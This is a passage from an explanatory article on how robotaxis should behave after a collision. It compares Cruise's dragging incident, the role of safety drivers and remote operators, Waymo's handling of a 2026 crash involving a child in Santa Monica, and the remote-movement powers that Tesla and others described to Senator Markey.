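A safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging and could also have called the emergency services. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* adds that drivers could have prevented many of the incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis blocked lanes or obstructed fire crews. Because a driver could have got out and looked, the car could also have moved off the road sooner once the woman was free.

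Having a driver in the car would solve only part of the problem. Koopman warns that people who supervise automation remotely react more slowly after long periods with nothing to do, and the same is probably true of people in the driver's seat. However, even a tired driver would have felt the wheel go over something.

Keeping a driver in each car is expensive. By Cruise's own ratio, one remote operator served 15 to 20 cars, each of which would have needed its own driver. A company that pays those drivers has the labor costs of a taxi service and more expensive cars, so keeping them makes sense mainly while the technology is unproven. Koopman thinks Cruise was still at that stage and removed its drivers early for business and publicity reasons. Senator Markey's office accepts that companies may run cars without drivers but argues that such cars need far more rigorous remote safeguards. Requiring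 a car to wait for human permission to move after a collision would be one such safeguard, but it could replace only what a driver does after the car has stopped.

### What companies do now

Waymo has not adopted a general rule that its cars must wait for human permission to move after a collision. It told Senator Markey that an alert asking an operator to confirm a collision should arrive within about 100 milliseconds, but that it designed its cars to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Waymo's *What to do after a collision*, written for other people involved in a crash, explains that the car may continue driving to reach a safe place to stop. A signal on the car's roof dome shows that the software has detected the collision.

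Waymo's response to a crash in Santa Monica, California, looked much closer to Koopman's proposal. On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old ran into the road between stopped vehicles near her school, and a Waymo car struck her. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA (2026) confirmed that it had no safety operator on board. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

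NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision. A remote operator in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. In a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school*, Waymo likewise said the car "remained stopped" before it moved to the roadside.

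This was the right order of events, and the operator made the call that apparently nobody at Cruise made. But neither Waymo nor the NTSB has explained why the car waited. Its software may treat a collision with a person differently from other collisions, or it may have failed to find a place to pull over. The NTSB's preliminary account also doesn't give the length of the wait. The case was easier than Cruise's because the girl had walked away from the car.

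Waymo's Event Response Team, made up of the company's most experienced remote operators, handles the aftermath of collisions. They collect data for reports to regulators and, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), arrange towing. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Letting only specialists move the car is sensible, but it protects a trapped person only if the car waits for a specialist to connect before moving.

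Of the seven companies that replied to Markey, only Waymo described what its cars do when they detect a collision, though he had not asked about this directly. Tesla gives its operators more power over a stopped car than the other companies described. It said they can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, and that they drive it remotely only as a last resort. Tesla wants to be able to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for emergency crews or its own staff. It may restrict some of these functions depending on the car's situation, but it did not tell Markey whether an operator must first make sure nobody is underneath the car.
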